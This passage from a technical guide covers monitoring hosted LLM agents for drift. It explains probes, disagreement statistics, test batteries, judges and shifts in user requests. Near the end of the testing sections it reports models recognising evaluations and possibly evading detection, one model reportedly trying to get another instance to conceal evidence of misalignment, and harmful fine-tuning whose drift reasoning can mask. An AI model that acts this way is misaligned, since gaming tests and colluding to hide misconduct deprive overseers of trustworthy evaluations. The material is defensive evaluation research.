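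Like other tests that detect any difference, these probes also raise alarms for harmless changes. One of the 37 suspected changes, at the provider Chutes, altered how tokens appeared as text but not their probabilities. In the audit of Llama endpoints, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much they differed in accuracy on a coding test. Some pairs were statistically far apart only because both endpoints failed nearly every problem in different ways. The probes can also miss a change that matters, since a tiny update can leave the reply to "x" almost unchanged and still affect the one tool call the refund agent depends on.

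It therefore makes sense to use a cheap probe to decide when to run an expensive test. The shop can't afford to run its 780-task paired comparison every hour, but it can afford a probe that costs a few dollars a year, and it can run the comparison when the probe raises an alarm. It should also run the comparison on a fixed schedule, since the probe will miss some changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) points to another use for the date of an alarm. If the model behind a name has changed, the provider's published evaluations and compliance documents may describe a model that customers no longer receive.

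## Repeated testing of capability and conduct

When a lightweight probe raises an alarm, the operator can rerun a fixed test set to find out what has changed. If the shop groups its tests by what each task requires (reading the refund policy, calling the order lookup, turning down a fraudulent claim), the rerun shows which groups' scores have changed. Some groups measure capability, which is what the model can do, and others measure conduct, which is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise, such as refusing, flattering the user or seeking access it doesn't need. An update can change conduct without changing capability, and test scores often mix the two.

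### The disagreement statistic

An average score can stay level while many individual decisions change. *RADE*, the deployment framework mentioned earlier, therefore compares consecutive versions of a system with a disagreement statistic:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here g(x) is a version's outcome for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. The operator estimates D as the share of test requests on which the two versions' outcomes differ.

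Suppose the shop tests both versions on the same 200 disputed refunds, and each approves 120, an average of 60%. The new version refuses 14 refunds that the old one approved and approves 14 that the old one refused. The average is unchanged, but 28 of the 200 decisions changed, so D is 14%. In general, if a share a of requests changes in one direction and a share b in the other, the average moves by a − b, while D is a + b.

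Real models can also change many of their answers while their overall accuracy changes much less. Chen and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 on a US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers may have changed from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, although 27.9% of its answers changed.

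D needs a null test, which compares two runs of the same version, as its baseline. On an opinion survey, two runs of one GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of a later version disagreed on 7.0%. The two versions differed from each other on 27% of answers, so most of that difference was a real change.

Suppose an agent approves a request with probability p before an update and q after it, and the runs are independent. D then exceeds the average of the two self-disagreement rates by (p − q)². A request that flips from certain approval to certain refusal contributes 1, the maximum. If the success probability of every task slips from 0.80 to 0.77, however, the excess is 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points, while the average success rate falls by 3 points. An operator needs the average success rate to detect a small decline spread over many tasks, and D to detect opposite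 flips that cancel out in that average.

*RADE* cautions that a high D is not a failure in itself, because the new outcomes may be better. D also misses changes within an outcome. If both versions approve a refund but the new one pays the wrong amount, g is the same, so the operator has to score correctness separately.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early project, *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023), sent the same 1,000 questions three times a day to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a model name that OpenAI updated to point to each new version. According to Chen and colleagues, it found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common benchmarks. Their own comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found much larger shifts. In one well-known result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers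 in March and 2.4% in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the primality test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In most cases neither had checked for divisors. The default guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability because the original test contained only primes. They also objected to the coding test, which failed any reply with text around the program and did not check whether the program was correct.

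Chen and colleagues then revised their study. They added 500 composite numbers and several new tasks, and scored the code again after removing the extra text. These are some of the revised results:

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
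| Code accepted as returned (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
| Sensitive questions answered (100) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The coding rows support the critique. GPT-4's programs had improved, but the June version put formatting marks around them, so the replies did not run as code.

GPT-4's 84.0% in March on the test of primes and composites is roughly what a model would score by spotting the easy composites and calling every other number prime. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right too, so it can't have guessed "prime" every time. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random, and about two thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, and the same strategy would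 also do about as well as GPT-4 did on their set.

The happy-number test gives better evidence of a real drop in performance, though again not of a lost ability. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. In March, GPT-4 scored 83.6% when instructed to work step by step and 27.0% without that instruction. In June the two scores were 35.2% and 32.0%, and the average reply had shrunk from 2,163 characters to 10. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had largely stopped writing out the steps that made the March version accurate.

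This distinction may not help somebody running a product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behaviour can break a working application even if a new prompt would recover the old ability. A change in behaviour can also improve an application. When Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering agent built with LangChain, a popular software framework, its exact-match score with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March score was low partly because the model sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the harness could not parse.

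In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named three general problems in evaluating language models: sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, doubt about whether a test measures what its name implies, and contamination of the training data with test questions. A better repeated test therefore has a balanced mix of correct answers, scores format separately from content, asks each question in several wordings, and reports how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question.

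### One model name, two months apart

The 2023 comparison used versions that OpenAI had labelled with dates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) instead tested one API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, on two dates in 2025. OpenAI offered this name so that developers could test the model behind ChatGPT.

Researchers studied how chatbots respond to delusional or conspiratorial users. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. A date-stamped version of GPT-5 graded every reply for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated their strength from 1 to 3. The researchers ran their tests in early October and compared the results with mid-August results on the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark.

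The model's bad behaviours outweighed its good ones roughly ten to one in August, and in October that ratio was roughly reversed. An older model, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored about the same on both dates. A change in the simulated user or the grader is therefore a less likely explanation, because it would probably have affected both models' scores. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the shift precisely, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

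Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a model can change so much under one name. This goes further than their evidence, because the name was an alias that OpenAI could point to a new version, and the result is weak evidence about pinned models. It does show that a test result for an alias should be recorded with its date. The change was also an improvement, so no operator would have learned about it from complaints.

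They also compared the API with ChatGPT's website, where research assistants held the same kinds of conversation by pasting in each message by hand. ChatGPT-4o's bad behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. An operator whose agent calls the API should test through the API, with the agent's own system prompt and settings, because results from the provider's chat product may not carry over.

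Totals can also hide changes within a conversation. On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less often afterwards, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is clearly better for a user whose state is getting worse.

### Known doses of harmful training

None of these studies showed how small a change it would have detected. Kaplan, whose null tests and equivalence bounds appeared earlier, addressed this in October 2026 by creating drift of known strength and checking whether the test detected it.

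The test consists of batteries of prompts, each measuring one tendency. The self-interest battery measures whether a model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. The oversight battery measures whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two batteries has 30 questions with six paraphrases per question, for a total of 180 prompts. A third battery has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without paraphrases. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the share of aligned replies.

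Paraphrasing a question reduces the influence of any one wording, but it does not replace asking more questions. Replies to the six paraphrases of a question are clustered, and in Kaplan's data this clustering multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In the worst case, 180 replies gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

To create the drift, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Some fraction of the answers, the dose, was subtly harmful, and the rest were correct. The comparison model received the same training with correct answers only, so any difference came from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning as such. Qwen can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. These are the changes in self-interest, in percentage points:

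| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning phase | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the harmful training seemed to have little effect on Qwen until harmful examples made up 90% of the data. With reasoning off, the same weights produced behaviour that shifted steadily as that share grew. Answers to new medical questions showed the same pattern. When 75% of the data was harmful, the model gave harmful advice on 2% of these questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

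Before the model answered, Kaplan also used a published method to measure how far its activations had moved in a direction associated with power-seeking. At the 75% dose, the activations had moved 71% as far as at the full dose. These measurements also need a comparison, because fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved the activations about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the shift. When the length of the reasoning was capped, drift at the 75% dose was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens. Meaningless filler, such as repeated dots, also seemed to hide some of the drift, although that result is less certain. The model reasoned its way to a bad position and then gave a good answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so that doesn't explain the effect. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may have changed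 the model's direct answers most, and that reasoning may restore the effect of its original safety training.

The drift was not completely hidden. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded any reply that ran out of tokens and asked again. When a later experiment cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, about 4 points of drift appeared at the 75% dose. Replies with the longest reasoning may show more drift, so a test that discards them can underestimate it.

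The smallest change the batteries can detect depends on the model. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its answers varied little, so 30 questions could reveal a shift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, or on Llama, the limit was between 6.5 and 11 points. The fall of 4.7 points at the 25% dose is therefore too small to count as a detection. For the 35 harmful requests, the limit was between 11 and 23 points. Changes in rare misconduct are even harder to detect. A study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

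A single overall score would probably have missed the drift. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, the fully harmful dose moved the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. (Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study because of that fall, and wrote new questions for it so as not to count a lucky result twice.)

An operator who validates an agent with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save money could expose tendencies that the tests never showed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it explained that it runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting and its capability evaluations at the highest. Low-effort tests should catch the kind of drift that Kaplan found, but an operator still needs results for the setting the agent runs at. Kaplan studied two small models that drifted because of deliberate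 fine-tuning, not provider updates, so nobody yet knows how often reasoning hides drift in large commercial models.

### When a judge's errors cancel

Kaplan's classifier is less capable than the best models an operator might want to test, but Kaplan argues that this hardly matters for drift. If a judge has the same blind spots and biases when it scores the old and new versions, its errors cancel in the comparison. The null test supports this argument, because two samples from one model come out equal no matter how wrong the individual labels are.

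The argument is right about zero but less so about the size of a change. Let a be the true share of good replies, s the share of good replies that the judge marks as good, and f the share of bad replies that it also marks as good. The measured score is s × a + f × (1 − a), so

measured change = (s − f) × true change

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.15, a real fall of 3 points is measured as 2.4 points. In a check, Kaplan's medical classifier labelled every correct answer as safe but only 77% of the known harmful answers as harmful. If it also detected 77% of the harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, the 42% harmful rate measured at the 75% dose would correspond to a true rate of about 55%.

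The errors cancel only if s and f are the same for both versions, and a model update can change them even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the shop's new model writes shorter replies, and the judge wrongly marks 10% of good short replies as bad, compared with 5% of good long ones. If 80% of replies are good both before and after the update, the score falls by 4 points. A null test would not detect this, because both of its samples come from one model with one style. People would have to grade some replies from each version to find it.

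Kaplan adds that the judge cannot detect a change that falls entirely within its blind spots or in a tendency that no question covers, and that no judge can help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. If the judge changes, the cancellation fails altogether. Kaplan therefore advises keeping every reply so that the operator can score old and new ones again with a single judge.

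### Regression tests for prompts

Published test batteries measure general tendencies, but an operator also needs to know whether the agent's own prompts still work. A prompt regression test has a saved input, the full prompt as the harness would send it, and a check on the result. For the refund agent, the test might check that the reply parses, the tool call has the right order number, and the refund appears in a test database. The operator runs the tests before moving to a new pinned version, and on a schedule if the agent uses an alias.

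Testing the full prompt matters because a model that can follow instructions separately may fail when they are combined. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 three simple formatting instructions, and its success rate on each changed by no more than 4 points between March and June 2023. When they asked it both to remove quotation marks and to add a comma to every word, its success rate fell by 24 points over the same period.

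The check should be exactly as strict as the harness. In another of their tests, GPT-4 had to give a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because the June version capitalised the answer. The capitals would have broken almost every call in software that compares the text exactly, but would not have affected software that ignores case.

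Requiring every test to pass can cause false alarms. If each of 50 tests passes 98% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of runs, even if nothing has changed. It is better to rerun the failed tests several times on both versions, on the same day. A test that still passes on the old version but keeps failing on the new one points to a specific fault, such as a renamed field or an ignored instruction, which the operator can fix in the prompt or the parser. The prompt can also cause a decline. Anthropic found a 3% drop by removing parts of a system prompt and retesting, a method called prompt ablation.

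*RADE* recommends running a fresh test set alongside the persistent one at every update. The persistent set allows a paired comparison, and the fresh set shows whether the result holds for requests that nobody has tuned the prompt to handle. If the score rises on the persistent set but not on the fresh one, the improvement may not extend to other requests.

### Stale, leaked and recognised tests

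A fixed test set loses value as the work around it changes. If the shop shortens its return period, some of the stored answers become wrong. If the tests become too easy, they can no longer show improvement. For example, in Kaplan's study, with reasoning on, a second judge gave 97% of the comparison model's replies the top score on a scale of 1 to 7.

Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that a popular benchmark becomes a target and may end up measuring familiarity with its format. They recommend generating new scenarios by program and varying them between rounds. They argue for this effect rather than measure it, but the precaution takes little effort. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution by using only the 50 newest easy problems from a programming site. A private test set is safer than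 a public one, but running it on a hosted model sends the questions to the provider every time.

Even a secret, up-to-date test set covers only the situations its writers thought of. Kirgis and colleagues note that their 20-turn conversations are far shorter than many real ones, and that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real users. Kaplan's test batteries use a chat format, which may miss what an agent does with tools. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent.

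The hardest problem to fix is that models can recognise tests, because this can make their conduct appear to improve. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate of misconduct is 8%. If a new version recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 4%. The operator would conclude that misconduct had halved, although the new version treats customers exactly as the old one did.

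Kaplan checked whether recognising a test affected the models' behaviour. Two judge models rated the batteries' prompts 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like tests. But answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning for 75% of prompts when 100 harmful medical exchanges preceded them, and its conduct didn't change in that condition either. This is reasonable evidence that recognition did not distort Kaplan's results, in which the drift was a side effect of training. It provides little evidence about a model that conceals its tendencies on purpose.

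Evidence that leading models recognise when they are being tested has grown during 2026. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's own incident reports described the model trying to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR therefore warned that it could become more concerned if future models show much less undesirable behaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. By November, OpenAI was reporting more signs that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, knew when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

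Counting how often a model mentions a test does not reliably show how often it recognises one. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the model's given scenario, and cautions that such reasoning may not stay legible in what the model writes. Kaplan suggests reading the model's internal state and drawing test questions unpredictably from real use, but tested neither defence against deliberate concealment. The operator of a hosted agent usually has no access to the internal state, so the remaining option is to test the agent on real requests, using copies of the tools that look and respond like the live ones.

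## Monitoring user requests and scoring live work

A fixed test set cannot show whether customers have started bringing the refund agent harder problems, so the operator has to track both what customers ask for and how often the agent succeeds.

### Measuring a shift in requests

Operators usually start by converting each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The last message alone may not contain enough context to identify the request. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who types only "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. They therefore included the ten preceding messages when they sorted each message by topic.

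Next, a program sorts the requests into groups and tracks each group's share of the traffic. A clustering algorithm can find groups of nearby embeddings in April's requests and assign each July request to the nearest group. Or people can write a list of task types and use a language model to label each request with one of them. Chatterji and colleagues used a list of 24 categories and compared the model's labels with human labels on a public set of conversations. A written list is easier to interpret, while clustering can reveal types of request that nobody thought to list. With either method, the operator must keep the groups and the models fixed, or a change in them will look like a change in customers' requests.

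The share of requests in each group doesn't show changes within a group. It may also not reveal a new kind of request. For example, the program would probably put the first questions about gift cards under "payments". Tracking how far requests lie from the centre of their group helps to catch such changes.

The operator can also skip the groups and run a two-sample test on the embeddings, comparing a recent window of traffic with a reference window. This can reveal changes that no single request would. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) addresses attackers who copy a model by sending it many queries. Each query is plausible alone, so the detector tests whether a whole window departs from ordinary traffic. Its threshold is set on harmless windows to keep false alarms rare, and the operator could set a threshold the same way. Like other two-sample tests,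 however, a test on the embeddings also reacts to harmless changes, and it doesn't show how the two windows differ.

To put the difference into words, the operator can give a language model a sample of requests from each month and have it propose descriptions, such as "July's customers mention gift cards more often". Models can easily propose differences that exist only in the sample, so the operator should check each description on other requests. If gift cards appear in 3% of 400 other April requests and 9% of 400 other July requests, the gap is more than three standard errors and the description is probably right, though it may be unrelated to the agent's failures.

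All these steps miss harder tasks that customers phrase in the old way. Two customers may both write "My kettle arrived broken, please refund me", when one paid with a single card and the other with a voucher and two cards, which takes three partial refunds. If the shop starts to accept split payments in June, the work gets harder while the text stays the same. The shop can catch this by adding to each request facts that were in the order record before the run, such as the number of payment methods. The number of tool calls is a poor measure of difficulty because a worse model or a faulty tool would also raise it, and the shop would then wrongly attribute the rise to customers' requests.

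### Comparisons of shift measures

Rabanser and colleagues compared shift detectors in 2018 by altering image data sets in known ways. The best method reduced each image to the outputs of a pretrained classifier and ran two-sample tests on them. Classifiers trained to tell old data from new were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful.

In a later comparison, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts by time, place and type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote). They then applied four measures of shift to samples of 1,000 prompts and, as a baseline, to random splits of the data.

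MAUVE was best at distinguishing real shifts from random splits. It compares how two sets of texts are distributed across clusters of embeddings, and its score is near 1 for similar sets and near 0 for very different ones. Perplexity, which measures how well a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones, hardly distinguished real shifts from random splits.

To see whether the shifts mattered, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three small models on data from one period, group or place and tested them on prompts from another. Each model competed against a version that had trained on data from the same source as the test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. These are averages over the three models:

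| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.96 | | |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The size of a shift predicted the harm poorly across different kinds of shift. Changing the type of user changed MAUVE least, but the models lost nearly as many comparisons as they did when the place changed. For shifts over time, the shift grew and the models lost more comparisons as the gap between training and testing widened.

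The 73% average loss is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the models lost. It doesn't measure how much worse their answers were, although the paper's abstract describes it as a large performance drop. The time comparisons were also a milder test, because both competitors had trained on the earlier months. WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, so the training data for two types of user may have differed in the answers as well as the prompts. The place comparisons may partly reflect language, because one of the example prompts from Paris is in French even though the study was meant to cover only English. The results are a reason not to treat a small measured shift as harmless, but they provide little evidence of how much a large hosted model's performance would drop.

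### How requests have changed in practice

The longest public record covers ChatGPT's consumer plans. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations and found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over the same year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. The topics shifted as well:

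| Topic | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Technical help | 12% | about 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | just over 7% |

Some of these shifts followed product changes. Multimedia requests jumped in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation capabilities, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that requests for technical help declined because programmers moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT. The share of work messages fell mainly because existing users changed their habits. An operator who compares only long-standing customers therefore excludes the effect of newcomers but does not hold the requests fixed.

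The mix of user requests can change noticeably within three months. Anthropic's Economic Index report of March 2026 compares a week in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, personal use rose from 35% to 42%, and the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%. Anthropic attributes part of the change to winter holidays and an influx of more casual new users.

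User requests can change within days. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 replaces one-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use was about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by April 16 they had dropped sharply. The weekend increase in personal use is about twice the 7-point rise between November and February. A monitor that compares each Saturday with the Friday before it would raise an alarm every week, so the reference window should cover the same days of the week as the data being checked and, where possible, the same season.

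Less data is available on agents. The March report found that sales outreach and market trading, two kinds of automated work, had at least doubled their shares of the traffic that other companies' software sends directly to Claude. The June report found that Claude Code users do more server design and debugging on weekdays, and more agent design, trading and games at weekends. Agent requests are also harder to count, because Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, which Anthropic's method labels as separate tasks. An update to the harness could therefore change the measured mix even if what users want stays the same. Operators should count users' tasks rather than harness calls.

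Few organisations outside the large AI companies have detailed records of this kind. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold most of the data, and that public data sets lean toward casual use. A shop's own traces are a better guide to its customers than the labs' data or the public data sets.

### Correcting for a changed mix

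A change in the mix of requests can lower an agent's success rate even when its skill hasn't changed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If 75% of requests are easy, its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 80%. If the easy share falls to 50%, the rate is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50, or 70%.

Reweighting the new runs to the old mix removes this effect. The weights are the old shares divided by the new ones:

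weight = 0.75 / 0.50 = 1.5 for easy requests, and 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5 for hard ones

In 1,000 new runs, 450 of the 500 easy ones and 250 of the 500 hard ones succeed. The weighted number of successes is 450 × 1.5 + 250 × 0.5 = 800, so the adjusted rate is 80%, the same as before. If it had been 76%, the operator would know that something besides the mix had changed.

The adjustment gets noisy when a type of request becomes rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 new requests are hard, each one counts 12.5 times, and the uncertainty in those 20 results alone gives the adjusted rate a standard error of about 2.8 points.

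Reweighting fails when a request type is new. Suppose gift-card questions make up 20% of July's requests, the agent succeeds on only 10% of them, and the rest of the requests are half easy and half hard. The real success rate is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 58%. Gift-card questions weren't in the old mix, so they get zero weight and the adjusted rate is still 80%. That rate is correct for the old kinds of request, but a manager who saw only this number would not learn that one customer in five was getting very poor service.

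Types that are too broad cause the opposite error. Suppose the "hard" type contains equal numbers of split payments, with a 40% success rate, and disputed refunds, with a 60% success rate. If every hard request in July is a split payment, the adjusted rate falls to 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 77.5%, and the agent seems to have become less skilled when it has not. The same happens when customers bring harder tasks but phrase them as before.

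Anthropic's March report makes this kind of adjustment, but compares groups of users rather than months. People who had joined at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, the gap was about 3 points, so roughly 2 of the 5 points came from differences in the tasks the two groups chose. Adding controls for the model, country and type of use brought the gap back to 4, which suggests that the split depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Claude judged which conversations were successful. If the gap is real, an influx of new users could lower an agent's success rate even if they brought the same tasks as everyone else.

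The June report breaks down a difference between two products in the same way. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats on a five-point scale of how much people left decisions to the model. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and one third came from a different mix of tasks.

### Estimating success from confidence

Reweighting needs a success rate for each type of request, and often nobody knows whether a live run succeeded. One way to estimate the rate is from the model's confidence. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of the answers given with 0.9 confidence are correct. When confidence is calibrated, its average over a batch estimates the share of correct answers without anyone checking them. If the agent in the mix example has a confidence of 0.9 on easy requests and 0.5 on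 hard ones, its average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.70 when the mix changes, which matches the fall in success.

A variant needs only a rough score that tends to be higher for right answers. The operator picks a cut-off so that the share of April runs scoring above it equals April's known success rate. The share of July runs scoring above the same cut-off is then the estimate of July's success rate. This works only if the relation between score and success stays the same.

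Both methods can track a shift in requests, as long as the agent's confidence is accurate within each kind of request. They can't be trusted after a model or tool change, because a new model may be more confident without being more accurate, and a tool can fail without the model receiving any sign of it. If the payment service drops one refund in ten but still returns "success", the real success rate falls from 80% to 72% while the agent's confidence stays at 0.80. The operator would have to check a sample of real outcomes to notice the drop, and could use that sample to measure the success rate directly.

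Agents also lack an obvious confidence score. Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and many providers don't return them. An operator can ask the model to state its confidence in words, or run the task several times and check how often the results agree. But an agent that misreads the refund policy may misread it the same way in every run.

### What user feedback measures

User feedback depends not only on what happened to users but also on what they asked for and who responds. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a summary of the ChatGPT study, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by about 7 to 1 (88% good) in conversations for self-expression and by about 2 to 1 (67% good) in multimedia and technical help. If a tenth of all conversations moved from self-expression to technical help, the overall share of good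 ones would fall by about 2 percentage points with no change in the model. Operators should therefore reweight feedback to a fixed mix of request types, as they would success rates.

Most users never leave a rating, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 800 of the refund agent's 1,000 customers are satisfied and 200 are not, and that 1% of the satisfied and 4% of the dissatisfied leave a rating. The shop gets eight good ratings and eight bad ones, so its agent appears to satisfy only half of its customers. If a new page design then doubles the response rate among satisfied customers, good ratings rise to 67% of the total, although the agent hasn't improved. A steady bias would have little effect on comparisons over time, but the bias can change.

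Customers who give up on the agent also stop rating it. Anthropic notes a similar problem in its comparison of old and new users, where the data omits people who joined a year ago and then left. Other customers may stay but, as described earlier, bring the agent only the tasks they trust it with. Ratings can also come too early. A customer who reads "your refund is on its way" may leave a good rating days before finding that no money has arrived.

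An operator can instead infer satisfaction from what users write next. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the quality of an interaction from the conversation so far and the two messages that followed. This covers people who never press a feedback button, but it requires further messages. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Agents that work from one instruction leave few reactions to analyse, so an operator can learn less this way as people delegate more work.

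### Scoring live runs with a judge

People can check only a small part of what agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Operators therefore have a judge score the live runs and people score a random sample.

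A judge's scores depend heavily on what it is given to read. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges had F1 scores between 0.19 and 0.22 without the source material behind an answer, and between 0.34 and 0.48 with it. A judge that reads only the refund agent's final message cannot check whether the refund exists. The shop should give the judge the tool results and the order record. It should also log the judge's input, since a harness update that cuts the tool results from the judge's prompt could change the scores without any change in the agent.

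A better judge does not necessarily detect a change in the system behind the answers. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested judges on deployments altered in six ways designed to keep the answers correct. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of the outputs, a smaller local model 89.3%, and simple rules 88.6%. These results show that a steady quality score is no evidence that the model is the same, so operators still need the probes described earlier. They don't show that the stronger judge was worse at its job, because accepting a correct answer is not a mistake.

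*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of model judges can agree with each other while drifting from human judgement, for instance by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones. It recommends comparing the judges with human or task-based standards.

### When the judge changes

A hosted judge can drift and make an unchanged agent seem worse. If the judge becomes more lenient, it can hide a real decline, which is more dangerous because no alarm goes off.

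Rescoring old traces can tell the two apart. Suppose the judge passed 80% of the refund agent's runs in April and 74% in July. The shop has the July judge rescore 200 saved April traces, 80% of which passed in April. It fails 12 that had passed and passes 2 that had failed, so the pass rate drops to 75%. The traces haven't changed, so the 5-point drop comes from the judge or from chance. With 14 changed verdicts, the standard error of the drop is about 1.8 points, so the judge probably became stricter, but the shop can't yet tell whether that explains the whole 6-point fall between April and July.

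Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, turns this check into a continuous monitor. It has three steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, people score a set of saved items, called anchors, and the operator never changes these items or their scores.
2. After every few live items, the current judge scores one anchor at random, and the program tracks the gap between its score and the human one.
3. A betting test of the kind described earlier watches the gap for a change in either direction, while another watches the live scores for a decline.

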